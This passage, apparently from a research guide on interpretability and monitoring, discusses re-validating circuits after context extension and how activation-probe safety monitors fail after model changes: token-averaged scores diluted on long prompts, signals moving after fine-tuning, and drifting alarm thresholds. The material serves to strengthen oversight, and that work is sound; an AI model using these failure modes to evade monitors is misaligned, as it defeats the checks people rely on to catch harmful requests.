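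The long-prompt searches find 25 of the original heads and about nine new ones, which together have a faithfulness of 0.88 at 16,000 tokens. The original claim therefore holds on short prompts in the extended checkpoint, but it must be revised to include the new heads at 16,000 tokens, where the original circuit is incomplete.

### When something depends on the circuit

How much of the procedure to carry out depends on the consequences of a mistake. A scientific description of the base checkpoint needs no re-checking if it names that checkpoint. If someone applies the description to the extended checkpoint, the first step of the procedure is a reasonable minimum, since an error would mainly lead to a correction in a later paper.

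Using the circuit to change the model's behaviour requires the first three steps and a wider range of templates. Wu, Tonin and Cevher patched a circuit found on one prompt to encourage plural verbs on another, but the model became more likely to choose a singular verb.

A safety monitor that reads a circuit's signal needs the most re-checking, and the length sweep is essential for it. The closest evidence comes from probes, which face a similar problem. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their work informed the probes Google DeepMind deployed in Gemini. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, although the model had not changed. One likely cause is that the scores were averaged across tokens. If 50 suspicious tokens each score 1 and all others score 0, the average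 is 0.5 in a 100-token prompt and 0.005 in a 10,000-token prompt. Training on long prompts would have cost more than ten times as much, so Kramár and colleagues designed probes that use the highest-scoring tokens or passages instead.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) reports that probes lost accuracy when the underlying model was fine-tuned, and that retraining the probes recovered most of the loss. The signal was usually still there but had moved to a different direction in the hidden states. A circuit could therefore pass an ablation test both before and after further training, even if a monitor built on its old signal stops working.

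A monitor can also rank requests correctly and still flag the wrong number of them. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), an anonymous study of OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B, set each probe's threshold to give 5% false alarms and then moved the probe to other checkpoints. The rankings held, but the thresholds no longer gave 5% false alarms. If the rate rose from 5% to 8%, a service with a million harmless requests a day would get 30,000 more false alarms daily. If the rate fell, the monitor would miss more attacks.

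These updates were fine-tuning and other post-training, so the size of the effect after context extension is unknown. The effect is worth separating from those of other changes made at the same time. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) uses controls to distinguish the effect of a learned update from the effect of lower numerical precision, and repeats its test with three different splits of the prompts.

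Before anyone relies on a monitor in the extended model, the monitor should go through all four steps and get a new threshold, set on fresh traffic that includes long prompts. It also needs far more test prompts than a scientific claim does. Narrowing the acceptable change in the worked example from 0.05 to 0.01 would take about 25 times as many prompts for the same relative precision. Rare failures are even harder to rule out. If a monitor catches all of 200 test attacks, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. Showing that it misses fewer than one attack in 1,000 would take about 3,000 test attacks with no misses.
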